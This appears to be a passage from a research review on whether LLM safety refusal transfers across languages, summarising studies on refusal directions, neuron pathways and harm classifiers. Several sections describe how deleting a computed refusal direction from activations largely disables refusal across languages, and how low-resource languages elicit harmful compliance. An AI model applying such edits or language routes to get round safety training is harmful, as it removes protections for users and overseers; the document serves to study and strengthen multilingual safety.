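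English safety tests leave out some harms entirely. Lemofouet and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. A test translated from English probably wouldn't include those products, and the model needed to know that they were toxic rather than to refuse. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 test sets and found that they often miss variation within languages and harms specific to a culture. The size of the safety gap between languages is therefore largely unknown for such harms, particularly in African languages, which have few safety tests of their own.

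### Why released models are weak evidence about transfer

People outside Google can't tell from the refusal rates whether Gemma's selectivity of 85 points in Swahili comes from zero-shot transfer. It could be some of the best evidence for such transfer if Google trained Gemma to refuse only in English, because almost everything would have carried over, but it would show nothing about transfer if the training also included plenty of Swahili examples.

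Failures are ambiguous too. High compliance in Yoruba might mean that English safety training didn't transfer, or that the developer included some Yoruba examples and they didn't work. The first seems more likely, since Yoruba training data is scarce, but the model may also have failed to understand the requests. Outsiders can't calculate a transfer ratio, because they can measure only one Yoruba refusal rate for a released model, and it reflects whatever mixture of languages the developer used.

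Reports from leading laboratories don't necessarily fill these gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Averaged over the seven languages, the model avoided helping with the harm in 94.67% of cases, and it refused none of the harmless requests. Anthropic found only minimal differences between the same languages in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so large differences are unlikely in Fable 5.1. But none of the seven is low-resource by the Common Crawl rule, and the card's description of training doesn't list the languages of the safety examples.

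In Anthropic's tests, adding the system prompt from its chat app raised the model's share of safe answers from 94.67% to 99.53% without further training. Tests of a commercial service such as Gemini may likewise measure the effects of instructions and filters as well as what the model learned in training.

Academic papers don't always make the languages clear either. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that studies of English safety often documented their languages poorly. Researchers would need to search a released model's safety training data for the target language before using the model as evidence of transfer.

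## Do languages share one internal direction for refusal?

Outsiders can read and change the activations of an open model, even though they can't see which languages its developer used for safety training. Researchers have used this access to test whether refusal in Korean depends on the same internal variable as refusal in English.

The variable they usually study is the refusal direction. To compute it, they run the model on a set H of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones, and record the activation h(ℓ, t) at one layer ℓ and one position t near the end of each prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

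r = (1/|H|) Σ h(ℓ, t) over H − (1/|B|) Σ h(ℓ, t) over B

where |H| and |B| are the numbers of requests in each set. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to any one request, such as its topic, and leaves whatever distinguishes the two sets overall. That should include the model's readiness to refuse. It also includes any other consistent difference, for instance if the harmful requests were all shorter.

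To test whether the direction r causes refusal, which a difference in averages can't show, researchers change the model's activations as it runs. Removing r means deleting the part of each activation that lies along it, and adding r means making that part larger. Andy Arditi and colleagues did both in English in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Removing r largely disabled refusal of harmful requests in a range of chat models, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

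### Directions from well-covered languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* extended the test to the 14 languages of PolyRefuse, computing each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in one language. Removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language, in models from four families. In three of the models, removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction instead raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the languages in which the models normally refused. Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also worked well across languages.

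Adding the English, German or Thai direction had the opposite effect, reducing compliance to nearly zero in most languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance from 58% to 28%. A direction computed from Yoruba requests had little effect in most other languages, although its effect was somewhat stronger in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

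The effect also appears in models that start from masked text and fill in the gaps instead of writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that, in these models, English and Chinese directions each weakened refusal in the other language.

The PolyRefuse researchers attribute the transfer to geometry, because the directions are roughly parallel. They measured this with cosine similarity,

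cos(r₁, r₂) = (r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Between languages it was consistently high around the layers where they had computed the directions. A short calculation shows why this matters. If the English and Korean directions have cosine similarity c, removing the English one deletes a share c² of any signal along the Korean one. That is 81% for c = 0.9, but only 4% for c = 0.2.

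A model can have parallel refusal directions in two languages and still be less safe in one of them, because harmful requests in that language may move its activations less far along the shared direction.

### How this differs from evidence from training

An intervention changes one variable without training, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights at once. If the same edit to that variable switches refusal on or off in German, Thai and Korean, the model must be using it in much the same way for all three, which is close to the definition of a shared latent. Li and colleagues' editing of toxicity neurons in mGPT gave similar evidence, but from only one model.

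The interventions don't show how the shared direction arose, since the developers may have trained these models to refuse in German or Thai as well as in English.

These results also don't show that the direction represents harm. It might represent something closer to "begin by declining", which a model could use after identifying harmful requests differently in each language. Arditi and colleagues showed that the direction can trigger refusal even of harmless requests. The PolyRefuse addition test used only harmful requests, so compliance near zero in Thai might mean that the model was refusing everything in Thai. The researchers themselves describe the refusal direction as acting after the model identifies harm.

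Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were distinct, but steering a model with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) argues that successfully steering a model by adding one direction doesn't establish that a single direction reliably controls refusal. English and Thai could therefore have partly separate refusal directions that lead to the same final step.

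### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Ivanova repeated the removal test on Qwen2.5 14B, using English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik each as both a source of the direction and a target. The table shows compliance with harmful requests in each target language.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
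| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Deleting the English or Belarusian direction disabled refusal in many languages. Deleting the Bashkir direction hardly affected refusal in English, which shows that deleting just any direction doesn't disable refusal.

The Bashkir and Tajik columns are harder to read because the model complied with most of those requests anyway. Ivanova therefore calculates a normalised effect:

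normalised effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977. This was a large effect, although the rise was less than ten points, because it eliminated (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or about 81%, of the model's original refusals in Bashkir.

The measure becomes unstable when the starting rate is near 1, because the formula then divides by a small number. An error of one percentage point in the rate after removal changes the result by about 0.01 in English, 0.08 in Bashkir and 0.125 in Tajik. For example, the Belarusian direction's normalised effect in Bashkir was 0.13, based on a compliance rate for which Ivanova gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.9% to 92.1%. Even if the starting rate is exact, that interval corresponds to normalised effects from −0.08 to 0.35. The scale is also lopsided, with a maximum of 1 but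 a minimum in Bashkir of −7.3, which it would reach if compliance fell to zero.

Removing the supposed Bashkir refusal direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, in 27.8% of cases instead of 12.1% (a normalised effect of −1.30). This change is too large to be noise. The removal may have damaged the model's Bashkir, leading the judge to mistake some garbled replies for refusals.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. The results in Bashkir and Tajik fit this conclusion, but it understates the Tajik direction's effect in Belarusian and English. Removing that direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (a normalised effect of 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (0.30). Both starting rates are low enough for the normalised effects to be stable. The Tajik direction apparently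 contains part of the shared refusal direction.

The failures may also come from how researchers compute a direction. If a model rarely refuses in Bashkir, its activations on harmful Bashkir requests show little sign of refusal, and the difference between the averages mostly reflects other things. So a weak Bashkir direction is not evidence that Bashkir has its own refusal mechanism. Removing the English direction is a better test, and it eliminated most of the few refusals in both Bashkir and Tajik.

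Adding the English direction also worked, but only partly. Compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir, from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik, and from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian. The model could evidently refuse in Tajik much more often than it did without the added direction. But this test, too, used only harmful requests, and all of these results come from one model.

### When the directions aren't parallel

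In Ivanova's model, only the Belarusian refusal direction was nearly parallel to the English one at the layer used for the interventions. The Bashkir and English directions had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 at that layer. Similarity to English peaked at later layers for Bashkir and at earlier ones for Tajik.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports even less similarity in four African languages. The researchers used requests from a public English safety test, which were machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers. At layer 16 of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, the directions for Hausa, Twi and Amharic had cosine similarities with English between −0.15 and 0.14. Swahili reached 0.46 in Llama but was slightly negative in the other two. The researchers take this as strong evidence against a universal representation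 of harm, at least in these languages.

The measurements don't establish that conclusion, because Oppong and colleagues didn't add or remove any direction. In Ivanova's experiment, the English direction controlled refusal in Bashkir even though the Bashkir direction was at right angles to it. A similarity near zero could mean that Hausa has a separate mechanism, or just that harmful Hausa requests produce hardly any refusal signal.

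### Building the direction into the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, made the change permanent with a method they call rank-one safety injection. They modify each weight matrix W that writes into the model's running activations:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For any input z, the output changes by α(w̄ · z)ŝ, which always lies along ŝ. The researchers computed one direction from English requests and another from Arabic translations, then measured how often each modified model refused harmful requests in both languages.

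| Model | Tested in | Refusal before | With English direction | With Arabic direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 79.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arabic | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 95.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Yi 6B | English | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Yi 6B | Arabic | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |

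In Llama, the English and Arabic directions were almost interchangeable, and Qwen2.5 had little room to improve. In Yi, the English direction raised Arabic refusal by 43 points, while the Arabic direction raised it by only 16. A poor estimate of the Arabic direction can't fully explain this gap, because the same direction raised English refusal to 100%, although English needed a smaller push. With the English direction, Yi still answered 97.7% of harmless English requests, so the method didn't make it refuse everything in English. The Arabic test had no harmless requests, so it couldn't check for this.

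*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) reports the opposite result for Arabic. Adding an English direction to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B lowered Arabic refusal from 11% to 1%, and Faruna concludes that Arabic safety representations lie in a different region from English ones. But Abu Shairah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 98% of harmful Arabic requests before any change. Although the two studies used different requests, a gap that large suggests that Faruna's measure missed most Arabic refusals.

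Faruna's results for Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala also need careful interpretation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the English direction raised refusal by 96 to 100 percentage points in all four languages. In a sample of replies, a human reader judged 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala to be genuine. In the smaller models, most apparent refusals were only statements that the model didn't understand the language. Llama 3 8B also refused nearly every harmless request once the direction was applied strongly enough to work. Faruna didn't test the 70B model on harmless requests.

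### Shared neurons and pathways

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons behind refusal. For each language, they identified the neurons that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for answering harmless ones. They then kept those also identified for English, fewer than 0.3% of the total. Suppressing these shared neurons in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B raised harmful-answer rates in languages other than English by 6 to 12 points, while suppressing the same number of random neurons raised them by at most 1.4 points.

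Miao and colleagues built on this by looking at connections between neurons in adjacent layers. They connect two neurons if the pair tends to be active together on harmful requests more than on harmless ones, or if changing the first affects the second more than changing a random neuron would. The connected neurons form a language's safety pathway, and its shared pathway is the part that also belongs to the English one:

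shared pathway(L) = pathway(L) ∩ pathway(English)

Suppressing the shared pathways raised harmful-answer rates on AdvBench-x from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3 8B. Suppressing random pathways of the same size changed the rates by less than a percentage point. So refusal in the other languages depends on parts of the network that English also uses. But the size of the increase is hard to interpret, because suppressing each language's entire pathway in Qwen3, which includes the shared part, raised the rate less, to 82.7%.

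Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights in the English pathway, 0.46% to 0.71% of each model's total, on English safety examples and their translations. The table compares the resulting average harmful-answer rates on MultiJail with those from other ways of choosing which weights to train.

| Model | Before | English pathway | Random pathways, same size | Adapters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
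| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 2.5% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1% | 8.3% | 26.9% | 24.9% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The paper concludes that the choice of weights matters more than their number. The Qwen3 results support this best, but the figures after pathway training are identical to those in another of the paper's tables, which is supposed to cover a different set of languages, so one of the two may be wrong. The evidence is weaker in Llama, where random pathways achieved 85% of the improvement, and in Gemma, where adapters did exactly as well as the English pathway. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the trained models refused at most 5.6%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing indiscriminately, at least on that test.

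Most of these gains aren't zero-shot transfer, because the training data included translations. In a separate experiment on Gemma, Miao and colleagues left out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali one at a time and tested the model in the missing language. The average harmful-answer rate on MultiJail still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, and all five languages improved.

However, training the same pathway only on English didn't improve Qwen3's results on MultiJail. Miao and colleagues' analysis allows for this, because two languages can use the same weights for refusal while their training examples push those weights in incompatible directions.

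## When refusal fails, does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, it may not represent the Amharic request as harmful. Or it may represent the harm much as it does in English without that representation leading to a refusal. The replies look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out which happened.

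If the model misses the harm, harmful and harmless Amharic requests should produce similar activations along a refusal direction computed from other languages. Strengthening that signal wouldn't help, because the model would refuse both kinds of request equally often. If the model recognises the harm but fails to act on it, the direction should still separate the two kinds, and strengthening the signal should restore refusal of the harmful requests. The concept of harm would then have carried over to Amharic, and only its connection to refusal would be weak.

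The failure can also happen earlier, if the model doesn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goals of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. A model may also understand harmful language and still repeat it. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tests separately whether a model interprets derogatory Bangla expressions correctly and whether it avoids repeating them. Its hypothesis is that, in low-resource languages, a model can have one of these abilities without the other.

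### Evidence that models miss the harm

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* favours the first explanation. The researchers measured how distinctly harmful and harmless requests cluster, using the silhouette score. If a request's average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

This score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.50 in English, compared with 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. English also scored highest in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The harmful requests that the models failed to refuse fell between the two groups.

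However, Llama's score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, where the model refuses far more reliably. The researchers explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that isn't well separated from the harmless requests. Even so, a measure that ranks Yoruba above German can't explain why the model refuses more reliably in German. Distances between activations also depend on topic and wording, which can hide a clear difference between harmful and harmless requests along a single direction.

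### A direction that still separates the requests

Aziz and colleagues looked along one direction instead. They computed a refusal direction r from requests in ten high-resource languages pooled together, and gave each request x in all 23 of their languages a score:

s(x) = h(x) · r / ‖r‖

where h(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt. They read it at the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most, which was layer 15 in Qwen2.5 7B, 20 in Gemma 2 9B and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. The score therefore measures something that affects refusal, at least in high-resource languages.

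They measured separation with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that harmless requests tend to score higher. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. In several cases the AUC was high even though the model refused few harmful requests.

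The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. If a model refuses only when the score passes a roughly fixed threshold, many of these requests would fall below it but still score higher than harmless ones. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations, refusal rose, but it took a larger addition to reach peak refusal in lower-resource languages.

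### Moving the threshold

Aziz and colleagues used the score to classify requests, labeling those above a threshold harmful. Thresholds set on high-resource languages often worked badly in low-resource ones, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well, so the existing direction contained information that the examples alone didn't supply.

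They then built a method that changes the model's behaviour without training its weights. A small classifier labels each request as harmful or harmless, using the activations along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. The method adds the refusal direction for requests labelled harmful and removes it for those labelled harmless. The table shows average refusal selectivity in the six low-resource languages.

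| Model | Unmodified | Classifier given high-resource examples only | Classifier also given 32 harmful and 32 harmless target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the same examples, two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, scored only 33.6 and 6.8. CAST did no better than the unmodified models, which scored 34.0, and AdaSteer did much worse because it made the models refuse 52.8% of harmless requests. The new method's improvement over the unmodified models, to 54.5, is a better measure of its effect than its lead over either earlier method.

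The results for Qwen and Gemma without target-language examples are the best evidence here that the models already had a usable signal. In Llama, the method made selectivity worse without such examples and helped only after the classifier was given them.

Even with those examples, the models failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests, for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the remaining failures harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the remaining failures harmful, but adding the direction didn't produce a refusal. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen still failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests after the direction was added. This may be because Qwen can't write a clear refusal in Amharic, as the judge was told to count garbled replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined.

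The paper's title calls these failures "action failures, not representation failures". The text claims only that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of them. The experiments support this narrower claim well.

### Literal and culturally adapted requests

Oppong and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Besides literal translations of harmful requests, they tested versions that native speakers had rewritten to fit local usage and culture. They then calculated how much of the English signal remained at layer 16:

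retained signal = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) = cos(r_en, r_L) × ‖r_L‖ / ‖r_en‖

Here r_en and r_L are the refusal directions for English and language L. If we score requests along r_en, the retained signal is the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in language L, divided by the same gap in English.

| Language | Mistral 7B, literal | Mistral 7B, adapted | Llama 3.1 8B, literal | Llama 3.1 8B, adapted | Qwen2.5 7B, literal | Qwen2.5 7B, adapted |
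|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −2.9% | −1.6% | −3.7% | 1.0% | −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | 1.9% | −7.4% | −7.6% | −1.2% | 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | −7.7% | 27.3% | 27.7% | −1.1% | −2.3% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.46 with the English one and was 59% as long, and multiplying the two gives 27%. Half of the results for literal translations were negative, meaning harmless requests scored higher on average than harmful ones.

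Cultural adaptation never changed the retained signal by more than 3.2 percentage points. Within each language, the directions for literal and adapted requests were also nearly parallel, with cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the meaning of both versions but don't connect it to refusal. However, both directions come from subtracting the same harmless average, which itself makes them similar. Some adaptations were also slight. In the two Swahili examples the paper prints, the versions differ by only a word or two. So the small effect doesn't show that models handle culturally specific expressions of harm as well as direct translations.

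To connect these measurements to behaviour, the researchers estimated how likely the models were to begin a reply with a phrase from a list of standard refusals. The average probability was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for adapted ones. This measure probably misses many refusals. It gives about 0.2% for Swahili, but even Qwen refused 23% of harmful Swahili requests in Aziz and colleagues' tests. The requests were different, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Native speakers who read the replies also found repetition, switches into unrelated languages and corrupted Amharic script, which suggests that some failures began before the model could assess harm.

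### Can both sets of results be right?

Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues both tested Swahili and Amharic in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A small example shows how far their results conflict. Suppose that harmful scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and harmless scores follow one with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is then also normal, so

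AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) derives the same formula for medical tests.

Let both standard deviations be 1, and let the English means be 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The model refuses any request that scores above 2. The last column shows what happens if we move the threshold to halfway between the two means.

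| Case | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | AUC | Harmful requests refused, threshold at 2 | Harmful / harmless refused, threshold halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 98% | 98% / 2% |
| Both groups 2 points lower | 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 50% | 98% / 2% |
| 50% of the English gap | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 50% | 84% / 16% |
| 27% of the English gap | 1.09 | 0 | 0.78 | 18% | 71% / 29% |
| −7% of the English gap | −0.30 | 0 | 0.42 | 1% | No useful threshold |

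Moving the threshold repairs refusal completely if all scores fall by the same amount. If the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests shrinks, moving the threshold still helps, but the model refuses more harmless requests. A high AUC isn't enough to show that a signal is intact, since halving the gap lowers the AUC only from 0.998 to 0.92.

Llama's 27% for Swahili is therefore compatible with a fair AUC, but the negative results aren't, because the formula gives an AUC below 0.5 whenever the harmful mean is below the harmless mean, whatever the standard deviations. Literal Amharic requests in Llama and literal requests in both languages in Qwen should then have AUCs below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found values far above 0.5 in every language. Real scores may not be exactly normal, but that probably doesn't explain such a large disagreement.

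### Why the measurements disagree

The difference in layers can't explain much of the conflict in Qwen, because Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. It could matter more in Llama, where they used layers 10 and 16, because similarity to the English direction varied by layer in Ivanova's model.

The reference directions differed too. Pooling ten languages should average out some features specific to English, and in Qwen and Gemma, removing the pooled direction reduced refusal more than removing the English one. But a classifier trained only on English can also separate requests in these languages. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained one on Qwen2.5 7B's activations and obtained AUCs of 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic.

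The remaining difference, the requests, is the most likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same English requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless examples from a different dataset for each language, and these datasets weren't translations of each other. The Twi examples, for instance, came from a collection of parallel English and Twi text. Each direction therefore partly reflects differences between the datasets.

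A mismatch of this kind can hide a fully shared signal. Suppose harm contributes the same component, of length 1, to both the English and Twi directions, while differences between the datasets add a component of length 3 to each direction. Suppose also that the two dataset components are at right angles to harm and to each other. Each direction then has squared length 1 + 9 = 10, and their dot product is 1. The cosine similarity is 0.1 and the retained signal is 10%, although the harm component is identical in both languages. If the dataset components partly oppose each other, the retained signal can be negative.

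The requests used by Aziz and colleagues have the opposite weakness and probably make transfer look too strong rather than too weak. Translating the same harmful and harmless English requests into every language carries over any other difference between the two groups along with the difference in harm. Balani and Panda's first test used harmful and harmless requests from sources also used for PolyRefuse, and the length of the English prompt alone separated them with an AUC of 0.69. A model could also recognise a few words about crime or weapons and understand little else.

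### Harmless requests that look harmful

Balani and Panda reduced this problem with XSTest, a set of requests that pairs harmful wording with harmless lookalikes. Asking how to kill a computer process is harmless, for example, despite the verb. On XSTest, prompt length had an AUC of only 0.53. They trained classifiers on English activations and tested them on machine translations into nine languages, with these results:

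| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary harmless requests | Qwen2.5 7B, lookalikes | Aya Expanse 8B, ordinary harmless requests | Aya Expanse 8B, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

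The classifier distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones nearly as well in Swahili and Amharic as in English. When the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, it does much worse in Swahili and little better than guessing in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that Aziz and colleagues' method may work because even a weak signal can support a useful threshold.

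The paper's methods section describes both groups of XSTest requests as safe. This is presumably a mistake, because XSTest contains 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, the same numbers the researchers used.

Translation is a more serious concern, because the researchers used a small translation model and a single word may determine whether a lookalike is harmless. As a check, they translated the requests back into English and measured how many short character sequences matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This makes poor translation a less likely explanation, though a request can match its original closely and still have the crucial word wrong.

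The way models divide text into tokens may also matter. Qwen's tokenizer uses about 8 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, compared with about 1 in Mandarin. But the classifier did far better in Hindi than in Amharic, even though Hindi takes slightly more tokens. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training data.

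Their classifier also never saw target-language examples during training. It could have failed in Amharic because the model doesn't distinguish harmful requests from lookalikes in that language, or because the model distinguishes them along a different direction. Training a second classifier on Amharic would help show which explanation is right. Either one would count against a fully shared latent for this finer distinction, but only the first would mean that the model misses the harm.

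Some of the difficulty is unrelated to language. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested similar classifiers on 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic, without comparing languages. The classifiers' AUC was at least 0.996 on broad data but between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. With thresholds set on the broad data, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues measured their selectivity of 54.5 with ordinary harmless requests, so it might be much lower with closely matched ones.

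These results suggest that in Swahili and Amharic, Qwen can tell blunt requests for help with a crime from everyday tasks, but often fails to refuse the harmful ones. It may also miss the harm in requests that require closer reading, particularly in Amharic.

### How recognition leads to refusal

A model for Indian languages is a clearer example of failure to act. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model that reasons before answering, using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless request, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the refusal directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the English one, but they were shorter, at 22 to 25 units compared with 37. By Oppong and colleagues' measure, the retained signal was roughly 53% to 60%.

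Matching the harmless requests to the harmful ones therefore doesn't always remove the shared signal. But Sarvam's developers built the model for these languages, so the result may not extend to a language such as Twi, for which most models have little training text.

Kompella and Mahajan also computed a direction from the model's behaviour, by subtracting its average activations when it complied from those when it refused. This direction was almost at right angles to the one computed from harmful and harmless requests, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. The difference in activations between refusing and complying was largest in the late layers. Recognising harm and producing a refusal seem to be separate steps in this model, so it could recognise harm in Hindi and still fail to refuse.

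The harm signal can still trigger refusal in Indian languages. Adding it at layer 10 for every token of the reply made Sarvam refuse 65% of the harmful requests in these languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases. The 65% comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 78%, but it's clearly above the random-direction result.

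The failure may arise in the later layers. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly correlated with harm. The English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian-language list at layer 11, but only zero to two at the last layer. This drop in overlap could explain why a shared signal leads to refusal in one language and not in another, but the researchers didn't test whether increasing the overlap would restore refusal.

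### A classifier that only has to recognise harm

Another way to study recognition is to train a classifier, which never has to write a refusal. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built one to label text safe or unsafe in all 100 languages on which its base encoder, XLM-R, was pretrained. They grouped these languages into eight clusters by the similarity of their average vectors, then fine-tuned XLM-R on about 30,000 labelled English examples and their translations into 12 other languages. The 13 training languages included at least one from each cluster.

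They tested it in 11 languages outside the training set that they class as low-resource, including Hausa, Sinhala, Pashto and Javanese. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of texts labelled unsafe that really are) with recall R (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averaged over six test sets, the larger version of CREST scored 86.3 out of 100 in English, 83.9 in Hausa and 84.1 in Sinhala. The average for the 11 new languages was 84.8. In a separate experiment, a classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, slightly below the 84.7 of one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi classifier scored 86.1, slightly above the 85.6 of one trained on Sindhi.

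So a relatively small model can apply what it learns about harm to languages missing from its safety training. This doesn't show that Llama or Qwen recognises harm in Hausa, because XLM-R had different pretraining and CREST was trained on thousands of examples labelled for this task.

The averages may also overstate transfer. Some test sets, such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, consist of harmful requests, so a classifier that called everything unsafe would do very well on them. JBB-Behaviors is harder because it also includes harmless requests on similar topics. If half its requests are harmful, calling everything unsafe would score 67. The larger CREST scored 78.1 in English, an average of 73.7 in the 11 new languages, and 71.5 in Hausa. As with the lookalikes in XSTest, much of the apparent success in low-resource languages disappears when the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones.

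All of these non-English tests were machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of untranslated texts about culturally specific harms, the larger CREST scored 56.8 and the smaller version scored 69.4. Bansal and Mishra take these weaker results as a sign that training and testing on translations leaves CREST unable to recognise some harms.

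## Does fine-tuning that weakens safety in one language weaken it in others?

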